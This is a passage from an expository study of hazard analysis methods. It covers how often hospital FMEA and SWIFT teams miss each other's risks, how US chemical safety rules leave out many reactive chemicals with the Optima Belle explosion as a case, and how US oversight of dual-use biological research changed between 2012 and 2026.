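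Crawley answers that HAZOP has changed. The British guide to good practice, which he discusses, added material on computer-controlled processes in 2008 and on human factors in 2015. The 2015 edition included a study of a written procedure in which the team concluded that the procedure itself was dangerous. Guide words can evidently sometimes expose a bad intention, at least when the team applies them to instructions as well as pipes.

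Crawley also acknowledges that HAZOP has limits. After a water tank collapsed on an offshore platform, investigators could not explain it until they ran a HAZOP on the drawings. One guide word led a team member to realise that the slope of a vent pipe could let water collect and block the air, creating a vacuum. Crawley says a HAZOP before the accident would "probably not" have found this, although the slope was on the drawings.

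## Hospital hazards analysed more than once

As with HAZOP, a second team can show what a hospital's hazard analysis misses by analysing the same work and comparing the lists. Researchers in England did this at a clinic for patients taking a blood thinner and at two teaching hospitals, and each team missed most of what the other found.

### SWIFT and HFMEA

The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) began in the chemical industry as a quicker alternative to HAZOP. A SWIFT team examines a whole system, or a large piece of it, rather than each part in turn. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SWIFT*, a guide to the method, recommends a team of four to eight people. The team brainstorms questions before consulting a checklist, as in the combined what-if and checklist method, but covers one broad category at a time, such as maintenance or operating errors. The leader compiles the checklist from accident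 reports, laws and standards.

In the guide's example, a team studying the transfer of fuel from a tanker to another ship asks what would happen if the pump casing failed in cold weather. Cast iron pumps have cracked in the cold, so the team recommends checking whether this pump is cast iron.

The guide inconsistently tells leaders both to circulate the checklist beforehand and to keep it from the people brainstorming. It also warns that a SWIFT is hard to review for oversights because it has no formal structure to check against.

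The US Department of Veterans Affairs designed healthcare failure modes and effects analysis (HFMEA) in 2001, adapting failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) from industries such as aerospace and car making. A team first maps the steps of a process, then asks how each step could fail, why, and with what effect. If the step is "record the blood test result", someone could enter the wrong number, open the wrong patient's record or forget to enter anything. The team scores each failure for severity and likelihood, and uses a decision tree to help choose which ones to analyse further.

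### Two workshops at one clinic

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, compared the two methods at a north London service where pharmacists monitor patients taking warfarin. The drug prevents blood clots, but too much can cause bleeding, so patients have a blood test every six to eight weeks. Three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer from the staff attended each workshop. Nobody attended both, and none of them had used such methods before.

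The same facilitators led both workshops on one day, SWIFT for two hours and then HFMEA for six, including lunch. They used the same diagram of the clinic's work in both, and asked the SWIFT group "what if" questions about each step, such as "What if the patient list was not obtained". Their SWIFT was therefore closer to HFMEA than the Ministry of Defence's version is, which should have made the two lists more similar.

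The SWIFT group found 61 risks and the HFMEA group found 72. Two of the researchers compared the lists and decided whether each risk had a full match, a partial match or no match on the other list. The number of matches depends slightly on which list they started from, because one group sometimes split a risk that the other recorded as one.

| Step | SWIFT risks | Matched fully / partly by HFMEA | HFMEA risks | Matched fully / partly by SWIFT |
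|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain patient list | 16 | 3 / 1 | 8 | 2 / 1 |
| Invite patient | 7 | 1 / 2 | 12 | 2 / 3 |
| Schedule appointment | 5 | 0 / 1 | 13 | 0 / 1 |
| Obtain recent medical history | 13 | 6 / 2 | 14 | 5 / 4 |
| Obtain blood test result | 5 | 4 / 1 | 5 | 4 / 0 |
| Decide dose and next appointment | 10 | 1 / 4 | 8 | 1 / 4 |
| Conclude appointment | 5 | 2 / 0 | 12 | 2 / 1 |
| Total | 61 | 17 / 11 | 72 | 16 / 14 |

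Even with partial matches included, the HFMEA group found only 46% of the risks the SWIFT group identified, and the SWIFT group found 42% of those the HFMEA group identified. If a partial match counts as half, the figures fall to 37% and 32%. The groups agreed closely about the blood test but hardly at all about scheduling.

The HFMEA and SWIFT groups also had different priorities. The HFMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further. None of these had a full match on the SWIFT list and seven had no match at all, including a failure to make sure that the patient understands a new dose. Two of the SWIFT group's three priorities were on the HFMEA list, but the HFMEA group had not rated them as high risks.

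Potts and colleagues conclude that SWIFT appears less effective than HFMEA, but the evidence for this is weak. The HFMEA group had much more time, though it spent some of that time on scoring. Potts and colleagues also rely on participants' feedback, which they report inconsistently. According to the text, only HFMEA participants thought their workshop had identified new hazards, yet in the table of answers all five SWIFT participants said theirs had.

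### Known risks missing from both lists

The clinic already had other information about its risks from staff investigations of past incidents, researchers' interviews with employees, and a clinical governance board that met a few times a year. The investigations and interviews identified communication with other health services, particularly family doctors, as a serious problem, but it was largely absent from both workshops' lists. Neither group mentioned hygiene, needle injuries, or possible discrepancies between the clinic's electronic record and the paper record the patient carries. The HFMEA group discussed patients' understanding of their treatment more generally, but set the subject aside because it did not fit the structure of the analysis.

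None of these hazards was unprecedented. Some were missing because the diagram covered only work that the service directly controlled, which left out what happened when patients moved between services. The diagram also left out the suitability of the premises and the reliability of the blood-testing machine, both of which the board had discussed. The Ministry of Defence's version of SWIFT ends by asking the team whether there is "anything else", which might have prompted someone to raise some of these subjects. The diagram does less to explain why needle injuries were missing, because obtaining the blood test result was one of its steps.

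### Two antibiotics at two hospitals

The clinic's two groups differed in both method and membership, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of these two factors. In an earlier study, two teams drawn from two teaching hospitals in the same National Health Service trust used the same method, FMEA, to analyse how staff prescribed, gave and monitored the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) summarises the results. Each team listed about 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The teams did not agree on the five most important failures. One team made 26 recommendations and the other made 39, but only nine were the same.

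Each team therefore found about a third of the other's failures, much the same as at the clinic, where the methods differed. This suggests that who takes part may matter more than the choice between two similar methods. The comparison is rough, because the studies covered different work and may not have used the same standard for a match.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, tested the validity of the two antibiotic analyses in four ways. They first checked whether the teams had described the work correctly. A researcher followed pharmacists around the wards for two weeks, watched nurses prepare and give the drugs, and drew a separate map of the process. Its main steps matched the teams', so ignorance of how the work was done was not why the teams missed failures.

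For the second test, Shebl and colleagues sent the results to 56 professionals who had declined or been unable to join the teams. Only three replied, all senior doctors. One said the teams had overlooked important failures, such as those in checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age. Another was satisfied, and the third questioned the evidence behind the scoring scales. Three replies are too few to show how much the teams had missed.

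The third test compared the analyses with the trust's incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents over three years, 13 were of a type that the teams had identified. The other nine were seven omitted doses and two prescriptions for the wrong route into the body. Neither team had listed omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem. HAZOP's guide word "no" might have helped here.

The teams foresaw 59% of the reported incidents, but this figure does not measure their coverage because staff report only a small share of what goes wrong. In one comparison that Shebl and colleagues cite, reporting systems picked up about 6% of the adverse events found in a review of patients' records. A serious but rare failure might also not happen in three years. The teams' scores had little relation to the reports. They expected failures to be more frequent and more harmful than the database suggested.

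A later study of lung radiotherapy had a similar result. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021) found that an FMEA had not predicted 13 of 38 reported incidents. Nine of the 13 were delays or problems with appointment times. Only one, a technical fault that the manufacturer considered rare and unpredictable, might count as an unprecedented hazard.

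Shebl and colleagues' fourth test concerned the scoring. FMEA teams usually rate severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three numbers. Ratings of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do ratings of 8, 3 and 8. One extra point for severity raises the product to 256 in the first case but only to 216 in the second. The scales rank failures but don't measure the distance between them, so multiplying the ratings has no clear meaning. This is a problem for risk evaluation, but the list of failures can still be useful.

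### Estimating how many risks nobody found

Ecologists have a way to estimate how many animals they have not seen. Suppose they catch and mark 50 fish, put them back, and later catch 40, of which 10 have marks. A quarter of the later catch is marked, so the original 50 were probably about a quarter of all the fish, which makes 200 in total. This is the capture-recapture method:

total = (first list × second list) / overlap

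Software engineers use it to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a document. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* puts the minimum for suitable results at four inspectors, so an estimate from two workshops needs caution.

Potts and colleagues used Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small samples:

total = (first list + 1) × (second list + 1) / (overlap + 1) − 1

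With partial matches counted as half, the overlap is 22.5 starting from the SWIFT list and 23 starting from the HFMEA list. Using the average, 22.75, the estimated total is 62 × 73 / 23.75 − 1, or about 190 risks, which matches the published estimate. The two groups together found about 110, so about 80 would have been on neither list. On this estimate, the SWIFT group found 32% of the risks and the HFMEA group 38%. Potts and colleagues' confidence intervals for the overlap correspond to totals of roughly 140 to 280.

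*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out the conditions for using the method. The population must stay the same between the two counts, which is a safe assumption for workshops held on one day. Researchers must also recognise when both lists contain the same item. Every item must have the same chance of being found, and being on one list must not affect its chance of being on the other.

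Hazards are unlikely to meet these last requirements, because what is obvious to one team is usually obvious to the other. In an invented example, a clinic has 100 obvious hazards, which each team has a 70% chance of noticing, and 100 obscure ones, which each team has a 10% chance of noticing. Each team lists about 80 hazards, and about 50 are on both lists. The formula gives 80 × 80 / 50 = 128, but there are 200. If neither team could notice any of the obscure hazards, the estimate would fall to 100, and nothing in the calculation would indicate that the others existed.

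The same bias affects counts of disease. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that two databases often depend on the same hospital doctors, which makes the estimated number of cases too low. Detecting this dependence requires a third source. Potts and colleagues had a third source, the clinic's earlier safety work, but they compared it with the workshops only in general terms, so it cannot be used in the calculation. Since both groups used a diagram that left out other services, the figure of 190 is better understood as the number of risks that groups like these could find with that diagram.

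### Different words for the same risk

Overlap between teams can look low because they describe the same hazards differently. One team may write "wrong dose" where another lists five ways for a dose to be wrong. If researchers miss such matches, they underestimate coverage and overestimate the total number of hazards. Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu (2024), in *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews*, describe the same problem in official statistics, where a misspelt name can make one person look like two.

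Some of the clinic's results fit this explanation. When the two researchers first matched the lists, their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They added a category for partial matches because of such difficulties. Some of their decisions still look debatable. For example, they counted "Document incorrect dose", on the HFMEA list, as unmatched, although the SWIFT list included "incorrect insertion of dose and duration" in the record.

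The level of detail in a hazard analysis is partly the analysts' choice. Gilmore and Rowbottom's team recorded an undeliverable treatment plan as a single failure, though it could have many causes. They cite published analyses of radiosurgery that list anywhere from 86 to 409 failures.

Deciding which failures are new can be just as difficult. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) used four AI language models, including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to search for possible failures in radiotherapy planning software. After discarding duplicates and irrelevant suggestions, they kept 79 failures that earlier expert analyses had not listed. The highest-scoring one was "QA (quality assurance) step bypassed". An earlier analysis had included "necessary physics QA not performed", but Nair and colleagues counted theirs as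 new because the cause was different. In theirs, users skipped the check because they thought the software or a colleague had already done it, whereas the earlier analysis blamed too much trust in the automated plan.

The treatment of partial matches makes a large difference to the clinic's estimate, as the same formula shows.

| How partial matches count | Average overlap | Estimated total | Found by either group | Share found |
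|---|---|---|---|---|
| As no match | 16.5 | 258 | about 117 | 45% |
| As half a match | 22.75 | 190 | about 110 | 58% |
| As a full match | 29 | 150 | 104 | 69% |

Even in the last row, each group found less than half of the estimated total. If the HFMEA group had found 80% of the SWIFT risks, 49 of the 61 would have had a match. The researchers found matches for only 28, even counting partial ones, so they would have had to overlook 21. Differences in wording probably explain some of the disagreement, but they are unlikely to explain most of it and cannot explain why both groups left out needle injuries.

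Clearer descriptions would make lists easier to compare. When nine physicists from different Canadian cancer centres scored the same list of failures, they disagreed at first partly because they interpreted the failures differently. Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026), in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, report that rewriting the failures as concrete scenarios reduced the disagreement. The study compared scores rather than lists, but concrete scenarios should also make it easier to tell whether two teams have found the same hazard.

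### Choosing a second team or method

If hazard lists differ mainly because different people write them, a hospital that repeats an analysis should bring in new people and have them write their list before seeing the old one. Changing the method but keeping the same team may add less. The new team also needs a different starting point, since two teams working from the same diagram are likely to miss the hazards it leaves out. At the clinic, a second diagram could have shown the patient's path from the family doctor to the clinic and back.

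It may also be useful to include people from another hospital. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* found that two hospitals using the same radiotherapy technique had only six of their 20 highest-scoring failures in common, while different professions shared nine or ten. However, some of the difference probably came from how each hospital carried out the treatment, so not every hazard listed by one would apply at the other.

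Staff time limits how often hospitals can do these analyses. Westgard quotes an estimate of 96 hours of staff time for a typical FMEA, though Gilmore and Rowbottom's took about 30 with an experienced facilitator. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at a Finnish children's department proposed 19 subjects for FMEA but completed only eight, and dropped seven of the others for lack of time.

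For a hospital in this position, a short SWIFT workshop with new people may be a better use of time than another full HFMEA. Potts and colleagues estimated that adding the two-hour SWIFT raised the share of risks found from 38% to 58%. Reading incident reports can also fill gaps with little effort, except for hazards that have never occurred before. Gilmore and Rowbottom added four failures to their list this way, and the antibiotic teams would have learned about omitted doses from such reports.

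## US chemical safety rules and the reactive chemicals they left out

Unlike staff at the Finnish hospital, chemical companies in the United States often cannot choose which processes to analyse for hazards. Two federal rules require a formal hazard analysis of any process that uses certain chemicals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, issued its Process Safety Management standard in 1992. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which protects the public and the environment, issued its Risk Management Program rule in 1996.

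The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents but has no power to make rules. The CSB's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) examined how the two rules deal with reactive chemicals, which can explode, catch fire or give off toxic gas when they break down or mix with other substances.

### A list that decides who has to look for hazards

OSHA's standard lists 131 chemicals, each with a threshold quantity. For ammonia, the threshold is 10,000 pounds, or about 4.5 tonnes. The standard also applies to any process with at least 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid or gas in one place, and to companies that make explosives or fireworks. EPA wrote its own list of 130 chemicals, which it chose because they were toxic or flammable.

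A plant manager therefore has to answer a closed question: does this process contain a listed chemical at or above its threshold? If so, the company must carry out a hazard analysis, by HAZOP or another accepted method, and run a wider safety programme that includes training and accident investigation. If not, neither rule requires an analysis. An early "No" in an OiRA checklist has a similar effect because it hides later questions.

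This suits toxic chemicals fairly well, because chlorine, for example, is poisonous at any plant. Reactivity depends much more on what people do with a substance. A chemical may be stable in a cool warehouse but break down violently in a heated vessel, or it may be harmless until it touches water, rust or the contents of the next tank.

OSHA chose its reactive chemicals from a 1975 list by the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which rated chemicals for instability from 0 to 4. OSHA took the 38 chemicals rated 3 or 4. NFPA had designed the ratings to help emergency crews, not to decide which plants needed a hazard analysis. The ratings describe a pure substance in storage and do not cover its reactions with other chemicals, except water. NFPA had also rated only 325 substances, whereas more than 200,000 appear in national and international regulations.

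A 1999 accident at Whitehall Leather in Michigan was caused by mixing two chemicals, a hazard that no list of single substances could describe. A driver arrived at night with a load of sodium hydrosulfide. The shift supervisor had only ever received "pickle acid" at night, so he assumed this load was the same and sent the driver to the pickle acid tank, which held ferrous sulfate. The two chemicals reacted to form hydrogen sulfide gas, which killed the driver. Neither chemical was on OSHA's list or had an NFPA rating.

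Companies whose chemicals are on neither list still have a general legal duty to protect people from serious hazards. To enforce its version of this duty, OSHA must show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. Industry standards can help prove both points, but CSB found none for managing reactive hazards. EPA had only once used its power to issue orders under its own version of the duty for a reactive hazard.

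### Counting reactive accidents

CSB searched more than 40 sources, including government databases, technical journals and news reports, for accidents between January 1980 and June 2001 in which an uncontrolled chemical reaction was the main cause. It kept only those with serious consequences, such as injury, evacuation or major damage. It left out transport, laboratories, mining, explosives manufacture and ordinary fires. It found 167 accidents that met these criteria, of which 48 killed a total of 108 people.

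CSB then checked whether the chemicals involved came under the two rules.

| Chemicals involved | OSHA's standard | EPA's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the rule | 30% of accidents | 20% of accidents |
| Not covered | 50% | 60% |
| Could not be determined | 20% | 20% |

These percentages describe the lists, not how well the rules worked. CSB included accidents from before the rules existed, and it usually could not tell whether a plant had enough of a listed chemical to reach the threshold. EPA's figure can be 20% even though its list has no chemicals chosen for their reactivity, because a toxic or flammable chemical can also be reactive.

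The count also cannot show how often reactive accidents happen or whether they were becoming more common. CSB describes it as only a sample. No single database recorded such accidents properly, and companies had reported to EPA only a quarter of those that happened from June 1994 to June 1999. The count excludes minor accidents and near misses by design, so the 48 fatal cases do not mean that 29% of uncontrolled reactions kill someone.

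The study shows that serious reactive accidents regularly involved chemicals for which neither rule required a hazard analysis. It does not show that unlisted chemicals are more dangerous than listed ones, because that would require knowing how many plants used each kind. For example, if nine tenths of all chemical processes were outside OSHA's standard but only half of the accidents were, the listed processes would have the higher accident rate.

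Being on the list did not guarantee safety either. Hydroxylamine was on OSHA's list of reactive chemicals, with an NFPA rating of 3. In 1999, Concept Sciences was making its first full-scale batch in Pennsylvania when the hydroxylamine exploded, killing four employees and a worker at a neighbouring business. Hydroxylamine can decompose explosively at concentrations of about 85%, and the last recorded concentration in the tank was 86%. The company knew about the hazard but had not properly evaluated it.

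### Known hazards outside the rules

More than 90% of the 167 accidents involved reactive hazards already documented in literature available to chemical companies. CSB found information on causes for only 37 accidents, and just one of these involved a previously unknown reactive hazard. Yet at least half of the 167 accidents involved chemicals that OSHA's standard did not cover.

The 90% figure probably makes the hazards look easier to find than they were. Investigators know which reaction to look up after an accident, but an engineer trying to prevent one might have to consider every pair of chemicals on site, at every temperature they might reach. That difficulty is a reason to search more systematically, which many companies were not doing. Five of the nine companies that answered CSB's questions about computer tools for predicting dangerous reactions considered the tools "not valuable".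 In a separate trade association survey, only two of ten companies used reactivity test results to identify hazards.

Some of the knowledge was also private. One company CSB visited had a database of more than 60,000 reactivity test results. Companies generally did not share such data, partly because they feared legal liability or wanted to protect trade secrets. A firm could therefore be unaware of a hazard that another firm handling the same chemical knew well.

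### The Optima Belle explosion

On 8 December 2020 a dryer exploded at Optima Belle, a contract manufacturer in West Virginia. One employee died, and the authorities told people within two miles to stay indoors for more than four hours because of a chlorine release. CSB's *Fatal Chemical Decomposition Reaction and Explosion at Optima Belle LLC* (2023) traces the accident to a hazard that others in the industry already knew about.

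Neither federal rule covered the substance, sodium dichloroisocyanurate dihydrate, a white powder that releases chlorine and is used for cleaning and disinfecting. Its manufacturer, Clearon, hired Optima Belle through a broker to remove the water from it.

Clearon had previously dried the powder on a fluidised bed, which blows hot air through the material. Optima Belle planned to use a closed, rotating metal dryer heated from outside by steam. None of the three companies had dried the powder this way before, and they did not test the method in a laboratory or at small scale. The first batch weighed about four tonnes.

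The most important question was how hot the powder could safely get. Different sources gave very different answers.

| Temperature | What it referred to |
|---|---|
| 45–65°C | Industry estimates from the 1990s of when the packaged powder could start to heat itself |
| 60°C | Clearon's limit for storage |
| 80°C | A competitor's warning that decomposition could become self-sustaining above this point |
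| 81°C | The start of a runaway reaction in a closed container, in tests after the explosion |
| 100–130°C | The temperature at which Clearon told Optima Belle to dry the powder |
| 240–250°C | The decomposition temperature on Clearon's safety data sheet |

In the 1970s and 1980s, Olin, a previous owner of Clearon's business, had tested how the powder decomposed, and a 1989 paper described the work. The Clearon employee who compiled the technical information for Optima Belle was probably unaware of this paper. Optima Belle also consulted PubChem, a free government database, which had too little information to reveal the hazard, according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*.

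Optima Belle carried out a hazard analysis, and the form included the relevant question of whether the team had evaluated the effects of abnormal temperatures. The team answered "Too hot- greater than 200C decomposition", noted some release of chlorine, and recorded no action. The steam system could heat the dryer only to about 130°C, so on these figures overheating seemed impossible.

The form prompted the team to consider temperature, and they thought of decomposition, but they had the wrong number, which is a different failure from leaving a hazard off the form. Clearon's documents did contain clues, including a warning against an undefined "excessive temperature" and an unexplained storage limit of 60°C. That limit might have led somebody to ask why a powder supposedly safe up to 240°C could not be stored at 70°C.

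On the day of the explosion, operators stopped the dryer at about 8:13 p.m. to investigate dark specks in the powder. They turned off the steam but did not apply cooling water, although the emergency procedure called for it whenever the dryer stopped rotating. The temperature kept rising without steam, which suggests that the powder was already heating itself. Staff were still concentrating on the specks, which they thought came from corroded valves. The dryer exploded about an hour and a half after they stopped it.

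CSB argues that if either rule had covered the powder, Optima Belle would have needed safety systems that could have prevented the explosion. That may be right, but requiring a hazard analysis by law would not have been enough alone, because the company had already done one. OSHA's standard also requires companies to collect thermal stability data, which was what was missing. However, it lets them use safety data sheets that contain the necessary information. A company that trusted Clearon's sheet could have copied the 240°C figure and believed it had complied.

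The regulations did not list the hazard, but it was already known. Clearon's predecessor had studied it, and a competitor had put a warning on its data sheet. Only the combination of this powder and this kind of dryer was new to the companies involved.

### Longer lists, criteria and duties to test

After an explosion at Napp Technologies in New Jersey killed five workers in 1995, six labour unions asked OSHA to add chemicals with NFPA ratings of 1 and 2 to its list. Water had probably leaked into a blender containing aluminium powder, rated 1, and sodium hydrosulfite, rated 2. The longer list would have included both chemicals, but it would have helped much less with the other accidents in CSB's study.

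| NFPA instability rating | Share of the 167 accidents |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 0 | 21% |
| No published rating | 36% |

Even a list of every chemical that NFPA rates 1 or higher would have covered the chemicals in only 42% of the accidents. A fifth of the accidents involved chemicals rated 0, which NFPA considers stable even in a fire.

Regulators can also leave out a chemical that meets their own criterion. Ammonium nitrate fertiliser had a rating of 3, but OSHA left it off its list. CSB (2022) reports that OSHA considered adding it in the late 1990s but did not because of "resource constraints and other priorities". In 2013 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser company in West, Texas, killing 15 people. The company also stored more than three times the threshold quantity of ammonia, but OSHA exempted the company as a retailer. CSB wants OSHA to set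 up a formal procedure for adding chemicals.

A regulator could list groups of chemicals instead of individual ones. New Jersey's rules include groups that may become reactive when mixed with other substances. Chemists often define such groups by a functional group, a part of the molecule that tends to react in a characteristic way. The powder at Optima Belle has chlorine atoms bonded to nitrogen, so a rule for all such compounds would have covered it. The rule would also cover similar disinfectants in a warehouse where nobody intended to heat them, unless the regulator set suitable thresholds or exemptions.

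Another option is to replace a list of named chemicals with a measurable criterion, such as the heat a reaction releases. In 2002 New Jersey was considering a limit of 100 calories per gram, combined with a quantity large enough to produce a specified blast pressure 100 metres away. Tests after the Optima Belle explosion found that the powder released 1,077 joules (about 257 calories) per gram, well above that limit. The dried product released 434 joules (about 104 calories) per gram, so a small difference in measurement could have put it below the limit.

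A criterion like this can apply to a chemical that no regulator has heard of, but only after someone has tested it. It would have been less useful at Whitehall Leather, because someone would first have had to think of mixing the two chemicals, and the danger was toxic gas rather than heat. CSB therefore suggested that criteria could also include the release of toxic gas.

Regulators could instead require every company in certain industries to evaluate its own reactions, and apply the full rule if the evaluation showed that a catastrophe was possible. The evaluations could cover mixtures and unusual conditions that a list would miss, but a company that misunderstood its chemicals could exempt itself by mistake. Optima Belle had concluded that overheating was not a credible cause of decomposition, and might well have concluded the same in a required evaluation. Requiring the company to test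 the powder in a closed container would have been more reliable, because the test would have shown a runaway reaction at about 81°C.

European countries use safety cases, in which a company explains to a regulator why its plant is safe. An independent expert reviewing one might have questioned the gap between 60°C and 240°C. But the regulator has to employ enough experts to review safety cases, and a list of chemicals and a class of flammables still determine which European plants need one.

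Lists have advantages over all of these. A small company can check one in minutes without a chemist, an inspector can compare it with the stock on site, and both will usually reach the same answer. When the unions asked for a longer list, the main chemical and oil trade associations objected that the cost would be high, the benefit small and the burden heaviest for small firms. They had considered several alternatives and thought each had technical difficulties. EPA told CSB that it had not found a sound method for deciding which substances were reactive, and the law under which it wrote its rule requires a list.

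The objections are strongest against a vague duty to consider reactivity, which an inspector would find hard to enforce. They are weaker against a list with a second step, in which a company whose chemicals were not listed could still be required to say whether it would heat them in a closed vessel or store them near something they might react with. If it would, it would have to produce a literature search and, if that left doubt, a test result. An inspector can check whether a test report exists. This would cost more than reading a list but much less than a full safety programme for every plant.

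In 2002, the CSB recommended that OSHA adopt objective criteria that account for mixtures and process conditions, and that it require companies to consult several sources of information. It also asked OSHA to make hazard analyses consider specific matters such as the highest safe operating temperature. The recommendation to consult several sources most directly addresses what went wrong at Optima Belle, where a second supplier's data sheet would have contradicted the first.

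### The rules in 2026

Neither agency had changed its rule to cover reactive hazards more fully by July 2023, when CSB (2023) repeated its call for action. By late 2022, CSB had investigated or was investigating 11 reactive accidents since the study, which killed 28 people in total. This count includes only the accidents CSB chose to investigate, so it is not a national total.

OSHA did eventually act on a smaller recommendation, which was to record reactive accidents in a way that would show whether prevention was improving. It declined in 2003 but began collecting this information in 2014. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* records that CSB closed the recommendation as acceptable in 2021.

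OSHA has made little progress in revising the standard itself. It asked for information on possible changes in 2013 and for further comments in 2022. J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025) reports that OSHA moved the project to its "long-term actions" in September 2025. The law firm Orr & Reno explains that this category is for items on which OSHA expects to take no new regulatory action within 12 months. The project was still in that category in the government's next agenda, which was published on 3 July 2026, according to Johnson's *New Regulatory Agenda Updates OSHA Standards Action* (2026).

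EPA has said it intends to review its list with reactive hazards in mind. In May, CSB (2026) asked for an update and still classed its 2002 recommendation as open. EPA has also proposed to remove or weaken many requirements it added to its rule in 2024. EPA (2026) says it aims to avoid duplicating OSHA's requirements and to remove burdensome requirements where no specific data show that they reduce accidents. CSB replies that repealing requirements before companies have fully adopted them makes it impossible to measure whether they work.

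EPA expected to publish the final version of the rule in late 2026, according to *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a history of the rule by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. In June, EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. Beveridge & Diamond notes that the changes would affect several requirements due to take effect in May 2027, but they mainly concern plants the rule already covers.

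One proposed change would remove wording that explicitly tells companies to consider natural hazards and power cuts in their hazard analyses. EPA says the wording is unnecessary because companies already have to consider natural hazards. CSB disagrees, citing a 2022 government audit that found the earlier rule did not explicitly require them to. Even if EPA is right about the law, the wording may still be a useful prompt, because people in the car experiment gave too little weight to familiar causes that were missing from their list.

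## Questionnaires on dangerous biological research

US policy on dangerous biological research also began with a list, but the government has moved further from it than OSHA and EPA have from their lists of chemicals. Scientists who want federal money now have to judge whether their own experiments could help somebody cause harm or start an outbreak. They answer first because they usually understand the work best, but other people review their answers because the scientists also want the grant.

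Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose but produces knowledge or materials that someone could also use to do harm. The US government has called it "dual use research of concern" when misuse would take little or no further work and could seriously threaten public health, farming, the environment or national security. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024) traces the debate to at least 2001, when an article appeared about a "killer mousepox virus". In 2005, British funders began to screen grant applications for possible misuse, but *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that little became public about how reviewers made these assessments.

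### From 15 agents to any organism

A 2012 policy set out what kinds of dangerous biological research federal funding agencies should look for, and a 2014 policy gave universities and other research institutions a role in identifying it. Both relied on two questions: whether a project used any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and, if so, whether it involved any of seven types of experiment, such as one that could make the agent resistant to treatment. Someone had to decide whether the work was "of concern" only if both answers were yes. A scientist can answer the first question by checking the lab's materials. The second looks just as simple but requires a prediction, because an experiment can have unintended effects.

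The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) broadened the range of research covered. Category 1 still paired a list of agents with a list of outcomes, but the list of agents was much longer and there were nine outcomes instead of seven. Category 2 had no fixed list of agents. It covered any pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness, including any that an experiment might create, and paired these pathogens with four outcomes or actions.

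In both categories, the outcome had to be "reasonably anticipated", meaning that experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that were technically possible but highly unlikely did not count. The definition gave no percentage, so two honest scientists could agree that an outcome had a 1% chance and still answer differently.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. One day earlier, the White House issued an executive order that called for a replacement and suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function research gives an organism new properties or strengthens existing ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has since rescinded its notice that it would apply the 2024 policy from May (NIH, 2025). In September, Reason (2025) reported that the order's deadlines had passed without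 a new policy.

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It counts research on any harmful organism or toxin as dangerous if the research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could have "significant negative societal consequences". Agencies may not fund such research. Research that might meet this definition is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and agencies may fund it only after an outside review.

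| | 2012 and 2014 policies | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms and toxins covered | 15 on a list | A longer list, plus any pathogen with pandemic potential | Any that can cause harm |
| Outcomes of concern | 7 | 9 for listed agents, 4 for pandemic pathogens | 7 |
| Questions with a fairly clear answer | Is the agent on the list? | Is the agent on the list? | Does the work recreate an extinct organism? Does it involve a country or institution on a government list? |
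| Questions that need judgement | Could the experiment have one of the effects? How serious could misuse be? | The same, and could the pathogen cause a pandemic? | Could one of the outcomes occur? How badly could it affect society? |
| What follows a "Yes" | Review and a plan to reduce the risk | The same, with an extra panel for pandemic pathogens | No federal money if the work is dangerous, independent review if it might be |

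ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's summary, describes the earlier policies as "complex and subjective" and the new one as "a single, clear standard". The new policy is a single standard, but it does not seem less subjective, because it drops the agent list, which was the easiest part to apply. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls, says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that agencies could implement the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive".

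### What happens to an investigator's answer

Under the 2024 policy, the lead scientist, or principal investigator, told the funder if a proposal might fall into either category. The funder judged the scientific merit first and contacted the institution only if it was considering paying for the work. A committee at the institution then confirmed or corrected the investigator's answer, weighed the risks against the benefits and drafted a plan to reduce the risks. The funder had to approve the plan before the experiments in question could start. Proposals in Category 2 also went to a multidisciplinary panel at the funder's parent department.

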